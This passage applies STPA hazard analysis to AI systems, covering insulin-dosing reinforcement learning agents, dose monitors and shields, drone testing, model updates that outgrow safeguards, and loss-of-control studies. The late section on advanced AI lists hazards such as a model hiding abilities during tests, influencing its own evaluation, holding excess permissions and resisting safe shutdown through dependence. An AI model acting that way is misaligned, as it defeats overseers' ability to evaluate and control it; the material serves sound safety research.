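| Provided | It sets 4 units when glucose is a steady 200 mg/dL | Glucose falls towards 40 [H-1] |
| Too early or too late | It sets 2 units for a meal when glucose is 100 mg/dL and the patient will not eat for two hours | Glucose falls below 70 before the meal [H-1] |
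| | It sets the dose for a meal when the patient ate 90 minutes ago and glucose has reached 260 mg/dL | Glucose stays high for hours [H-2] |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It keeps a raised background rate of 2 units an hour when glucose has fallen to 90 mg/dL and is still falling | Glucose falls below 70 [H-1] |

The last row applies only if the device can give a continuous flow of insulin as well as single doses.

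One example in the PHASE supplement is that the agent sets "too large a dose". A tester could not check this because it leaves out the context. A UCA with all five parts could read "the agent (source) provides (type) a dose of 2 units (control action) when glucose is 200 mg/dL and 2 units from an earlier dose have yet to act (context), which gives the patient more insulin than needed (link to H-1)". The same dose would be right if no earlier insulin were active.

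### Insulin that is still at work

That context arises easily, because insulin takes time to reach the blood and then lowers glucose for hours. *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (Basu, Legault and colleagues, 2023) examines how this timing affects a learning agent. Rismani and colleagues cite this paper as the insulin research for this case.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Markov assumption, which is that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next. A glucose reading alone does not satisfy it. In the example, the agent correctly sets 2 units at noon, when glucose is 200 mg/dL. At half past twelve the insulin has not yet had any effect, and the reading is still 200. An agent that receives only this reading cannot distinguish the situation from the one at noon, so it sets another 2 units. Together,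 the 4 units lower glucose by 160, to 40 mg/dL. (The example ignores food and the glucose that the liver releases.)

Basu and colleagues' remedy is to add an estimate of the active insulin to each observation:

eₜ = λeₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₁

Here eₜ is the insulin still active just before the decision at step t, aₜ₋₁ is the previous dose, and λ (lambda) is the share, between 0 and 1, that remains active from one step to the next. With half-hour steps and a λ of 0.8, the estimate of active insulin at half past twelve is 2 units. These will lower glucose from 200 to 120, so the right dose is now zero. By one o'clock, 0.4 units have acted and glucose is 184. The remaining 1.6 units will lower it by another 64, so the predicted level is still 120.

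Basu and colleagues tested the idea on one virtual adult in the UVA/Padova simulator, a computer model of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts for preclinical testing. Their agents could give doses of 0 to 5 units. An agent earned 10 points for each step with glucose between 100 and 150 mg/dL and lost 1 point when glucose was low and falling or high and rising. If glucose went below 70 or above 200, the agent lost 100 points and the run ended. Each dose also carried a small penalty of 0.1 times the square of the dose.

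The agent that received only the glucose reading settled on a constant dose of 1 unit and did little better than a fixed rule written by hand. Two other agents, one given its recent doses and the other given the estimate of active insulin, scored much higher, and about equally. In ten test runs, however, the agent with the dose history often overdosed after meals, and runs ended soon afterwards because glucose fell too low. None of the runs by the agent with the estimate ended that way.

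The scores were therefore similar despite a difference in the more dangerous hazard. This is partly because the reward deducts the same 100 points for glucose below 70 as for glucose above 200, although Basu and colleagues note that low glucose is more dangerous. PHASE's list of loss scenarios already includes badly designed rewards, and this experiment provides a specific example. The experiment used only one virtual patient and a sensor with no noise. Basu and colleagues describe the absence of low-glucose endings as an observation about the policy, not a guarantee.

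The agent's estimate of active insulin can also be wrong. Suppose insulin leaves another patient's body more slowly, so λ should be 0.9. Two and a half hours after a dose of 2 units, the agent estimates that 0.8 units are still active when the true amount is 1.3. If the agent makes up the apparent shortfall, glucose will end about 20 mg/dL lower than intended. An analyst would want to require that someone measure λ for each patient and recheck it when the patient's health changes.

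In PHASE, the closest loss scenario for the device in operation is bad design or training of the algorithm, which is too general to derive this requirement from. The design boundary includes a more specific scenario, in which the agent's inputs leave out important physiological measurements. Because the unsafe dose and its cause belong to different boundaries, an analyst who examined only the device would miss the detail that the developer needs.

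### Malfunction, poor decision or poor coordination

Rismani and colleagues sort the UCAs from their three cases into groups:

- Functional UCAs come from a malfunction of the controller, as when the pump fails to release the required insulin.
- UCAs from poor design decisions or misuse include developers choosing the wrong threshold for an image generator's safety filter.
- UCAs from communication or coordination problems include a team receiving incomplete safety requirements, or receiving them too late to act on them.

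The insulin device's UCAs are mainly functional. In the sepsis case, poor decisions are prominent in the data and model boundaries, where people choose features and labels and decide how to tune the model. Coordination problems between the responsible-ML and product teams recur throughout the image generator's development.

Rismani and colleagues call the functional group the most common but do not count the UCAs in each group. They report 33 UCAs for the sepsis alert, 47 for the image generator and 17 for the insulin device in operation. The insulin device's 17 are too few to make the functional group the largest on their own. Many of the other 80 would also have to be malfunctions, but the paper's summaries of those 80 mostly describe decisions and coordination.

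The groups are also difficult to apply because they classify causes. The agent that sets 4 units when glucose is a steady 200 mg/dL could fall into any of the three groups. This is a functional UCA if a faulty sensor reported 280, a poor design decision if the developer left active insulin out of the observations, and a coordination problem if the doctor knew how long insulin acts but nobody asked. The UCA is the same in each case, and in step three the analyst does not yet know the cause. The groups would be more useful in step four, as a reminder to look for all three kinds of cause before choosing a remedy.

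### Is timing less important in AI systems?

According to Rismani and colleagues, UCAs in AI systems differ from traditional ones because they often depend on social context rather than technical timing. The insulin device doesn't fit this claim well, because both of its hazards concern the dose a patient needs "at a given time", and one of the agent's two commands to the pump sets the time of delivery. In the example, a half-hour difference in timing makes a correct dose of 2 units dangerous.

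The claim is only that this happens frequently, so one case does not refute it. But the paper's image generator also has many timing problems. When the responsible-ML team sends its filtering requirements after the product team has processed the data, the UCA is "too late" in the *STPA Handbook*'s sense. The delay has a social cause, a backlog of reviews. Timing describes how an action is unsafe and social context can explain why it happened, so a UCA can involve both. The time scales do differ, since the insulin agent has minutes or hours and the team preparing a dataset may have weeks.

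### A pump that ignores a correct command

PHASE's main example of a functional UCA is the pump that fails to release insulin. If a blocked tube keeps a correct dose of 2 units from the patient, the agent's command was still safe, so strict STPA places the blockage in step four, like the closed clamp on the infusion pump's line. Senczyszyn and colleagues also place improperly executed actions in step four.

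Rismani and colleagues list the blocked pump as a UCA because their diagram treats the pump as a controller. This is defensible for a pump whose software can refuse or postpone a dose, but less so for a motor that turns when commanded. Their treatment of the glucose sensor is harder to defend. They list "monitor glucose level" as a control action from the sensor to the agent, but a reading is feedback because it informs the agent without constraining it. An analyst who moved the sensor's errors and the blocked pump to step four would have fewer than 17 UCAs, but the device would be no safer.

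The distinction matters when the analyst derives requirements, because the agent can issue the right command and still act wrongly later if the pump doesn't carry it out. Suppose the agent prevents overdoses by calculating active insulin from its own commands, as in the remedy for repeated dosing. If the tube is blocked, it records 2 active units that never entered the body. Glucose stays at 200, but the agent expects those 2 units to bring it down to 120, so it withholds insulin and prolongs the underdose. The analyst should therefore require the pump to measure how much insulin it has delivered and report this to the agent, and require the agent to use only the delivered amount in its calculation. Requiring only that the pump deliver the dose would restate the goal without addressing this error.

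### Testing a learned policy in parts

Rismani and colleagues analysed the insulin device on paper. They could list wrong doses but could not say how often a trained agent would set one, or under what conditions. RL-STPA, the adaptation by Senczyszyn and colleagues, adds tests of the trained policy. It has five main stages:

1. The analysts define losses, hazards and constraints as in ordinary STPA.
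2. They split the mission into subtasks instead of drawing a conventional control structure. They can divide it by time, group situations in which the neural network shows similar activity, or ask experts. The agent still trains on the whole mission with a single reward, so it can learn strategies that span several phases.
3. For each subtask, they identify UCAs using the four types.
4. They test the policy on each subtask, first under normal conditions and then with disturbances, and look for the conditions that accompany failures.
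5. They turn the results into operating limits and changes to training, retrain the agent and start again from the subtasks.

The disturbances in stage four have set ranges:

| What the analysts disturb | Range |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5; up to half of the field of view blocked; a delay of up to 5 frames |
| Actuators | A response up to 5 time steps late; random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 |
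| Environment | Wind of up to 40 miles per hour; fog from none to full density; moving obstacles |

With five levels for each of these eight disturbances, testing all 390,625 combinations 20 times each would take about 7.8 million runs. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose concentrating the tests on critical regions, though this requires some idea of where those regions are.

They demonstrated the method on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 metres per second, and leave its package within half a metre of the target. They divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing, and then trained the agent for 20 million steps. They report results for obstacle avoidance:

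| Obstacle | Wind in metres per second | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | 0 | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 | 95% |
| One tree | 9 | 55% |
| One tree | 18 | 40% |
| Three trees | 0 | 90% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength. The drone turned away too weakly among the three trees, and in medium wind it sometimes reacted too weakly and sometimes too strongly. This breakdown is more useful than a single success rate for the whole mission because developers can use it to identify which conditions the training lacked.

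The paper's results do not support its conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second if the obstacles resemble those in training. The baseline test had 20 runs. If the test at 4.5 metres per second also had 20, its 95 per cent success rate means one failure, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 25 per cent. The drone also came closer than 0.25 metres to the single tree when there was no wind. It did not crash, but coming too close is the first hazard on the paper's list, and analysts using STPA assume the worst case.

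A person or a program also has to enforce the wind limit by measuring the wind and keeping the drone on the ground when the wind exceeds the limit. This control action can itself be unsafe, for instance if the wind rises after take-off. The analysts replaced the control structure with a list of subtasks, which removed the diagram where this controller would have appeared. It would be better to keep both the control structure and the list.

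Senczyszyn and colleagues retrained the drone with 3 million more steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They do not report how the retrained drone performed, so the experiment shows that their tests can find weaknesses but not that the full cycle removes them. They acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee finding every loss scenario and may miss rare ones, and that it finds correlations without explaining the network's decisions. A real drone could also fail in ways the simulator does not reproduce.

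### When the next patient is different

For an insulin agent, the natural subtasks would be nights, meals and exercise, and the disturbances could include late sensor readings and blocked tubes. The most important disturbance may be a different patient. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with eight algorithms designed to learn within safety limits. Such an algorithm maximises the usual expected reward but must also satisfy:

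E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

Each c is the cost that the designers assign to undesirable events at one step, γ is the discount factor, and d is the highest total cost they will accept. The limit applies to the average over many runs, so a policy can satisfy it and still occasionally do something very dangerous. A constraint in STPA, by contrast, rules out the hazardous state altogether.

Kwon and colleagues trained each policy on a single virtual patient from one age group and with one form of diabetes, then tested it on nine others. In their simulator, the agent recommends insulin and meals, which the virtual patient may decline. Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patient's glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 83 to 89 per cent of the time. For the unseen patients, this fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, or two to three hours a day, to between 74 and 78 per cent. The eighth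 algorithm kept even the training patient in range only about 37 per cent of the time.

Training on one patient is a deliberately hard test, and training on many would probably make the drop smaller. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the tests ran for seven simulated days after training on single days. Even so, meeting a cost limit in training is no evidence that an agent will meet it for people unlike its training patients. Clinical trials have the same weakness, which was the reason for trying reinforcement learning. The context of an unsafe dose therefore has to include the patient's sensitivity to insulin as well as the glucose level.

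### Monitors that check each dose

Another safeguard is a separate program that checks each dose the agent proposes before the pump acts. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, built an early monitor of this kind using the STAMP accident model. They started from two hazards, too much and too little insulin. They then combined ranges of four quantities (glucose, active insulin and the rate at which each was changing) with four commands (increase, decrease, stop or maintain insulin). For each combination, they asked whether the command could lead to a hazard, as in STPA's third step.

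The result was 12 rules that a computer can check every five minutes. For example, if glucose is below target and falling while active insulin is rising and above a threshold, the controller must not increase insulin. This rule covers a case of repeated dosing like the earlier example. An engineer can read the rules, but Zhou and colleagues set the thresholds from data. They injected faults into a simulated controller and adjusted each threshold to fit the runs that ended in a hazard.

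The tests of the monitor used 20 virtual patients and two conventional controllers, neither of which involved reinforcement learning. Each patient went through 882 faults. With the OpenAPS controller, which already had safety features, about a third of the faults led to a hazard, on average about three hours later. The share ranged from 7 to 92 per cent across patients.

The monitor predicted hazards about two hours ahead, with an F1 score of 0.97 in one simulator and 0.98 in the other. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hazards caught, and a perfect score is 1. The monitor prevented only 54 per cent of the hazards, and its false alarms caused 8 new ones. A monitor based on a decision tree, a standard machine learning method, prevented 40 per cent and caused 227.

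One reason for the gap between prediction and prevention is that the device can only deliver insulin, which lowers glucose. If the body already has too much insulin, the device can only stop adding more. Accurate feedback is then of limited use because the controller has no action that corrects the excess.

For the three patients whose results Zhou and colleagues compare in detail, a monitor with thresholds from other patients missed 21 to 28 per cent of hazards, while one with the patient's own thresholds missed 2 per cent or less. A manufacturer would therefore need some days of data from each new patient, or a good simulation of that patient, to set the thresholds.

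The monitor would help with few of PHASE's seven loss scenarios. It can catch bad commands that result from poor training or a poor reward. But Zhou and colleagues assume that the sensor readings are sound or that some other method protects them, and three of the scenarios involve the sensor. If the sensor reports 200 mg/dL when the true level is 90, the agent and the monitor both receive the wrong number. The two scenarios involving the pump occur after the monitor has let the command through.

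Later monitors forecast glucose instead of relying on fixed rules alone. *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) combined a neural network's forecast with medical constraints to plan a series of corrective doses. In simulation it successfully handled 92.8 per cent of hazards, compared with 50.9 per cent for rules alone and 52.7 per cent for a purely data-driven method, and it caused no new hazards. This program also depends on sound sensor data. The work still concerned faults and attacks on conventional controllers, with good reason, since artificial pancreas systems had been the subject of 92 FDA recalls over the preceding decade.

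More recently, *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) applied the idea to a learned policy that doses insulin. A safety gate reduces or rejects a dose if the forecast, allowing for its uncertainty, indicates a risk of low glucose. In the UVA/Padova simulator, this cut the risk of low glucose by more than 60 per cent compared with other controllers.

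Kwon and colleagues added a similar check, which they call a shield, to their eight algorithms. It forecasts glucose for up to two hours after each of the agent's most likely actions and makes an action less likely if the forecast drops below 80 mg/dL. The actual limit is 70 mg/dL, so the forecast can be up to 10 mg/dL too high without glucose falling below the limit. If the forecast stays within that margin with a probability of, for example, 95 per cent, an action that passes the check keeps glucose at 70 mg/dL or above with at least that probability. This guarantee depends entirely on the forecast, and Kwon and colleagues note that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate it.

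For type 2 diabetes with a pump, the shield increased time in range by up to 14 percentage points. For type 1, it added 3 to 8 points for six algorithms and none for the other two. A simpler shield with fixed thresholds often made matters worse by acting as a second controller with its own unsafe control actions. It responded to high glucose with large doses, glucose then fell too low, the shield recommended food, and glucose rose again.

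Step three of STPA also applies to the forecasting shield. Kwon and colleagues switch off its forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors in that range made it recommend food repeatedly. If a patient's glucose is 75 and falling and the agent sets another dose, the shield will not intervene. Even when the forecasts are on, the shield only makes a risky action less likely, so the agent can still choose one.

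When blood glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks all insulin and calls for about 15 grams of carbohydrate. The pump cannot supply carbohydrate, so the patient has to eat it. This is the most important control action in an emergency, but PHASE's diagram of the device gives the patient no control actions. An analyst has to ask what happens when the patient is asleep or too confused to eat, and whether an alarm would wake someone who can help.

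## Loss scenarios when the system's capabilities change

The monitors and shields for an insulin agent rely on what engineers learned by testing the agent. If the agent's behavior later changes because it kept learning or its developers replaced it, those results may no longer apply. Rismani and colleagues treat this as a separate class of loss scenario. In these scenarios, developers retrain or update a model, or people begin to use it more widely, and the existing safeguards no longer fit, even if no component fails. The researchers call the class unique to AI because analysts normally apply STPA to systems with fixed capabilities, and they present it as one of PHASE's main contributions.

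The case studies give little evidence for loss scenarios that arise when the system's capabilities change. The main text describes these scenarios as recurring across the cases, but the supplement's summaries of loss scenarios for the nine boundaries mention no retraining or updates. The closest match is the product team that reuses old filter settings for a new image generator. Neither medical system was in service, so no clinician or patient had yet grown used to one version and then received another. These scenarios are a reasonable prediction about AI in use, but they need evidence from other sources.

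### Where a change appears in the control structure

Rismani and colleagues suggest recording a change in the model's output under the control action or information that a clinician or artist receives. A change in what the model has learned belongs under its process model, and a change in how people evaluate the model belongs under the feedback to the development team. A column for whatever has stayed the same is also helpful, because the danger comes from a part that still relies on the old behaviour.

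| Change | What is different in the diagram | What may now be out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Developers refit the sepsis model | The alert's control algorithm, and therefore its alarms | The physician's mental model of what an alarm, or silence, means |
| The insulin policy learns while in use | The agent's control algorithm, and therefore the dose it sets for the same readings | Earlier test results; the physician's and caregiver's expectations |
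| A company replaces the image model | The process that the filmmaker and the product team control | The filter settings; the filmmaker's mental model of what a prompt will produce |

The earlier sepsis alert example used 1,000 invented assessments, with sepsis developing in 50 of them. Suppose the developers refit the model to reduce false alarms. The new version detects 60 per cent of the sepsis cases instead of 80, and gives false alarms in 2 per cent of the other assessments instead of 10.

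| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 40 | 30 |
| False alarms | 95 | 19 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 20 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 30% | 61% |
| Share of silent assessments with sepsis | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Physicians will notice that alarms have become more reliable, because they examine the infant after each one. They are much less likely to notice that the absence of an alarm is now a less reliable sign that the infant is well, since a missed case comes to light hours later and nobody connects it with the system. Their mental model may even change in the wrong direction, if better alarms lead them to trust the whole system more.

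An insulin policy that learns in use can change without anyone deciding to release a new version. Suppose one unit normally lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, but only by 20 during a feverish infection. At a reading of 200 and a target of 120, the right dose rises from 2 units to 4, and the policy learns this over several days. If the patient then recovers before the policy has readjusted, and it gives 4 units at the next reading of 200, glucose falls to 40, which is dangerously low.

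In this example the physician needs to know that the policy has changed, but PHASE's diagram of the device has no arrow to a physician or developer. The retraining cycle in RL-STPA would not catch the problem either, because developers in that cycle retest the agent after retraining it, whereas this policy changes between tests.

### A new image model and an old habit

The hypothetical image generator case covers the whole sequence from an update to a loss. A filmmaker uses a public demo to draw storyboards for a film set in a city where the filmmaker has never lived, and posts some of the pictures online to promote the film. The system boundary includes the company's product team, the demo and the filmmaker.

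- L-1: A real person's reputation suffers.
- H-1: An unlabelled, realistic picture of a recognisable person in an event that never happened is on public display [L-1].

The product team chooses the model version and sets the filters. The filmmaker enters prompts, receives the pictures as feedback, and decides what to publish.

The first version of the model draws faces badly. The filmmaker has found that naming the city's mayor in a prompt produces a generic official of about the right age, in suitable clothes. This is a useful shortcut, and the results are safe to publish because nobody could recognise the mayor. The prompt filter blocks sexual and violent requests but has no rule about real people, since the model cannot draw a likeness.

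The company then releases a second version that draws faces much better. The company's tests show that picture quality has risen and that the filter blocks the same share of prompts as before. The filmmaker enters a familiar prompt, the mayor wading through a flooded street, and gets a good picture. The mayor is now recognisable in it, but the filmmaker can't tell because they don't know what the mayor looks like. The picture goes online, and people in the city take it for a photograph of a real flood that the mayor had failed to prepare for.

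The filmmaker's unsafe control action is publishing the picture when it shows a recognisable person in an invented event and has no label [H-1]. The filmmaker's habit could not create this context with the old model, so an analyst who examined the old demo might have left it out as impossible. The product team's unsafe control action is releasing the new version when the filter has no rule about real people.

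Step four identifies several causes. The filmmaker's mental model was correct for the old version, and nothing in the picture or from the company corrected it. The team tested how well the model did its old job but didn't test for new abilities. The filter still worked as specified, but its specification depended on a weakness that the model no longer had.

From these causes the analyst can derive requirements:

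- Before a release, the product team must run a sample of users' real prompts through both versions and look for results that only the new one can produce.
- The team must not release a version that can draw recognisable people until the filter covers prompts that name them.
- The demo must tell users about any new ability that changes what they need to check before publishing.

The notice is the weakest of these requirements because many users will not read it. Comparing versions is more useful, but it can reveal only the abilities that the sampled prompts bring out.

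### Older systems that outgrew their safeguards

The filter in this example fits a category already in the *STPA Handbook*. Leveson and Thomas list as a flaw a control algorithm that "becomes inadequate over time due to changes or degradation". They also tell analysts to consider changes over time in sensors, actuators, the controlled process and the environment.

In earlier writing, Leveson calls this pattern asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. One example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its engineers had reused guidance software from the Ariane 4. For the older rocket, engineers had reasoned that a certain number could never become too large for the space the software reserved for it. The Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and the number exceeded that limit.

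A chemical company made a similar mistake with a catalyst. Tests in the 1970s had found it inert, so engineers ruled it out as a cause of accidents. Its composition and manufacture changed over the years, and two of the company's plants had explosions involving it. According to Leveson and Thomas, the designers of a later plant still assumed it was inert, and that plant had a serious accident too.

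The *Handbook* has a chapter on catching such changes before an accident. It defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that an assumption behind a system's safety has failed, has become weak or is changing. The idea came from planning methods that the RAND Corporation developed for the US Army in the late 1980s. The chapter's main example is TCAS, which warns pilots of possible collisions with other aircraft. Its designers required it to work for aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots, because they assumed that commercial aircraft fly at no more than 600. They also assumed that, for about 20 years, there would be at most 24 aircraft within five nautical miles.

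A faster airliner would break the assumption about speed, and this new capability would make an existing safeguard inadequate. Earlier analysts therefore probably dealt with changing capabilities too.

People's behaviour can also drift away from the design. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. The safety of the airspace depended on having two controllers on duty and on airlines training pilots to obey TCAS when it contradicted a controller. Nobody had checked whether these conditions were being met. Leveson and Thomas report that the control centre had been leaving one controller alone at night for some time, and that the airline had gone a long time without giving its pilots this training.

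This class of loss scenario is therefore not unique to AI, but machine learning makes two parts of the analysis harder. The first is describing the change. An engineer who designs a faster aircraft knows its new top speed and can look up which requirements assumed 600 knots. A team that retrains an image model to draw better hands may also improve its faces without intending or documenting it. The *Handbook*'s advice on planned changes depends on tracing design features to the hazards they prevent. An unplanned ability has no design feature to trace, so the team has to discover it by testing.

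The other difficulty is that an update can add a control action. In the PHASE guideline, Rismani and colleagues point out that new capabilities of a generative model may appear as new control actions. Suppose a company connects a language model to a program that runs any valid command the model writes. If the old version could not write a working command to delete a database and the new one can, the model has a new control action even though nobody has connected anything new, and "delete the database" needs its own row in step three.

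The user's lack of control over the update is an old problem, though it may seem like a third difference. The chemical plant's designers probably had no say in how the catalyst's manufacture changed, just as the filmmaker had no say in the release of the new model.

### Loss of control over advanced AI

The mismatch between a model's abilities and its safeguards also appears in two studies of the most capable AI systems. Both concern loss of control, which can mean anything from a temporary lapse in oversight to a permanent loss of human power over AI. STAMP suits this subject because it explains accidents as failures of control.

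Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, built a list of prompts for analysts to use in step four. They took the simplest control loop, in which people control a process that contains an AI, and considered how each part could fail because of something particular to AI. The main text describes 16 loss scenarios, several of which involve change:

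- Rules that once suited the technology go out of date as it advances.
- Officials or companies relax the rules after a period without accidents, which may have been luck.
- People see that they should restrict or switch off the system, but have come to depend on it.
- The people in control underestimate the model, because it has gained new abilities or has hidden some of them during tests, and their safeguards suit a weaker system.
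- They overestimate the model and rely on it for work it cannot do.
- Conditions in use move away from those in training, and nobody detects that the model's behaviour has changed.

Barrett and colleagues fitted all of these into the ordinary parts of an STPA control loop. They placed updates and continued learning under the controller's process model and the controlled process, which is further evidence against treating them as a separate class. They also discuss Leveson's point that controls often decay for years before an accident. The people in charge grow complacent, their mental models go out of date, and weaknesses accumulate until an event exposes several at once. If investigators address only the triggering event, these weaknesses remain.

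Barrett and colleagues tested their list on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages. Many of the prompts were relevant, but the people who used them had also written them, so the exercise shows only that the list is usable. The study also leaves out systems with several AI agents, the layers of management and regulation above the operator, and systems that modify their own training. The last omission is a serious gap because some of the fastest changes in capability could come from those systems. It remains an open question whether the framework could apply to AI that exceeds human abilities. Barrett and colleagues suggest that it could still be useful, because designers who found that they could not draw an effective control structure would have a reason not to build the system.

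*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026) examines a more specific situation, a leading AI company whose own engineers use an AI agent to write code. The researchers count control as lost when people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. They modelled a generic company from public documents. In their control structure, an oversight team is at the top, followed by the software engineer, the agent and the company's code. Two of the six losses are central: the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure. The study lists eight hazards:

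- The AI has more permissions than its task requires.
- People or programs add its output to the company's systems without effective independent checks.
- Important feedback reaches people only after automated parts have filtered it.
- The safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy.
- The AI has a task beyond those for which the company has validated it.
- It acts faster than the people overseeing it can notice and respond.
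- It influences the criteria or data that people use to evaluate it.
- The company has come to depend on it in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier state.

Most of these hazards meet the *Handbook*'s criteria better than PHASE's do, because they describe system conditions instead of one person's mistake. The researchers then turned each hazard into constraints at three levels. For the mismatch, the first two constraints, described earlier, require the safeguards to match the model's actual capabilities and the company to detect and correct any shortfall. The third applies when the mismatch has caused a loss. The company must then stop the model, audit what it did in that period and repair the harm. It may restart the model only after someone has validated the safeguards against the abilities the model has shown.

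In one unsafe control action, the oversight team stops the model too late, after it has produced something harmful. The loss scenarios for this include a warning that reaches the team late and a company decision procedure that takes too long even though the team understands the problem at once. A language model helped to write about 250 such scenarios, and a second copy of it grouped them into 35 general types. The researchers warn that using a language model may have affected which scenarios they considered.

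They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks for harm that arises when normal variations in everyday work combine, and identified two ways the mismatch could develop. If the company upgrades the model, its behaviour changes suddenly while the controls still suit the old version. The controls may also weaken over months, as exceptions to the rules accumulate and the amount of code to review grows but the review requirements stay the same. Because everyone is under the same pressure to work faster, several safeguards can weaken together, and a second check may then miss the same problems as the first.

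STPA identified the mismatch as a hazard, and FRAM described how ordinary work could gradually produce it. An analyst who follows only STPA's four basic steps may therefore overlook slow drift, even though the *Handbook* covers it in a later chapter.

A third method checks whether published plans describe complete control loops. It showed that the plans do not fully specify who may change the scope of a model's use. The public documents identify an executive-level safety team that can allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. They do not name anyone with the authority to pause or restrict use later. The companies may well have such a person, but outsiders cannot verify this.

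The researchers report that STPA needed little adaptation. They had no operational data, so they could not confirm that any of the hazards occurs in practice, and they chose not to rank the hazards. Their study is not an independent confirmation of the 2025 study, because Sean Fillingham is an author of both.

### What should trigger a fresh analysis

The PHASE guideline advises analysts to update their work, especially when the control diagram changes. Analysts who waited for the diagram to change would miss the example of the mayor, because the update left the boxes and arrows the same. They would also miss the refitted sepsis model and the policy that learned during a fever.

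It is safer to tie the trigger to the assumptions behind each safeguard. Leveson and Thomas use the word signpost for a future event or change that tells people to check an assumption again. They recommend recording, for every leading indicator, the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what to do if it has failed. For the three cases, the record might look like this:

| Assumption | When and how to check it | What to do if it fails |
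|---|---|---|
| The sepsis alert misses no more cases than the version the physicians know | Before each refit, on past records; every month, by counting sepsis cases that had no alarm | Keep the old version, or explain the change to physicians before switching |
| One unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by about as much as the policy expects | After an illness, a new medicine or several low readings, by comparing expected and actual glucose | Return to the last tested policy and ask the physician to review the dose |
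| The image demo cannot draw a recognisable person | Before each new version, with a set of test prompts; after any complaint from a person pictured | Withhold the version until the filter covers real people |

Wider use should also be a signpost, such as when a hospital extends the alert to infants born at term or a company lets a language model run commands it previously only suggested. The model is the same in both cases, but the contexts in which its actions are safe may differ.

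If the analyst has linked every safety requirement to its loss scenario, unsafe control action and hazard, they can respond to a failed assumption by reviewing only the affected parts of the analysis instead of starting again from step one. Leveson and Thomas warn that without these links, a new analysis can cost so much that companies skip it. Because people tend to explain away warnings that conflict with a deadline, they also advise companies to decide on the response in advance and to consider giving the checks to people outside the project. The checks should continue even after a long period without accidents, which can lead people to believe that the risk has fallen when it hasn't.

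American rules for medical devices contain a trigger of this kind. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to include a predetermined change control plan in its application for a device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application. In final guidance for AI, published in December 2024, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The plan should also state whether the software will update itself or people will release each update, and whether a change will apply to all devices or only some. An insulin policy that adapts to one patient would be an automatic, local change.

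In STPA terms, the plan limits the control action "release an update", and the manufacturer must go back to the FDA for a significant change outside those limits. The FDA can also require updated labelling as the system changes, which would help correct a user's outdated mental model. A manufacturer can plan for a refit that raises the alarm threshold, but planning for an ability that nobody expects is much harder. The plan also does not bind the hospital. Managers might require physicians to follow an alert they could previously ignore, even though the manufacturer has changed nothing, so the hospital needs its own rule for when to repeat the analysis.

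## Is it the learning paradigm or the human's role that changes the analysis?

When a hospital makes an optional alert mandatory, it changes the human's role and leaves the model alone. When developers retrain the model, they do the opposite. Rismani and colleagues hold that both kinds of difference matter enough that analysts should not treat AI as a single, uniform technology. They do not set out their argument in steps, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

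- What an analyst finds with STPA depends on who controls what, and on each controller's decision rule, beliefs and feedback.
- The learning paradigm changes the AI's decision rule and beliefs.
- The interaction mode changes who controls what.
- Therefore, an analyst who uses one template for every AI system will miss hazards.

### How well the premises hold

The type of machine learning and the human's role change steps two to four of STPA almost by definition, since in those steps the analyst draws the controllers and examines what they do and why. They do not change step one, where the analyst identifies losses and hazards. "The patient receives a larger dose than needed" is a hazard whether a nurse, a fixed program or a learned policy sets the dose. The most visible difference among the PHASE cases is that only the image generator has no safety-critical loss, mainly because of what people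 use it for. A hospital that let a generative model write prescriptions would have to list patients' deaths among the losses.

To test whether the learning paradigm changes the analysis, suppose two neural networks of the same size learn to suggest drug doses from the same hospital records. One learns by supervised learning to suggest the dose that the doctor gave, and the other learns by reinforcement learning to choose doses that lead to survival. If the doctors often left low blood pressure untreated, the supervised network will learn to do the same. The reinforcement learning network is not trained to copy that habit, but it may learn to avoid a helpful drug because doctors gave it mainly to the sickest patients, many of whom died.

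The type of learning changes the analysis mainly in step four of STPA, where the analyst identifies loss scenarios. The control diagram and the list of unsafe doses are the same for both networks. For the supervised network, the analyst has to ask how good the doctors' decisions were. For the reinforcement learning network, the analyst has to ask what the reward measures and what the records leave out.

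The premise about interaction modes is almost true by definition, because the modes differ in who issues the last control action. An experiment with intensive care physicians, described below, gives some numbers on the separate question of how much a person's presence changes the outcome.

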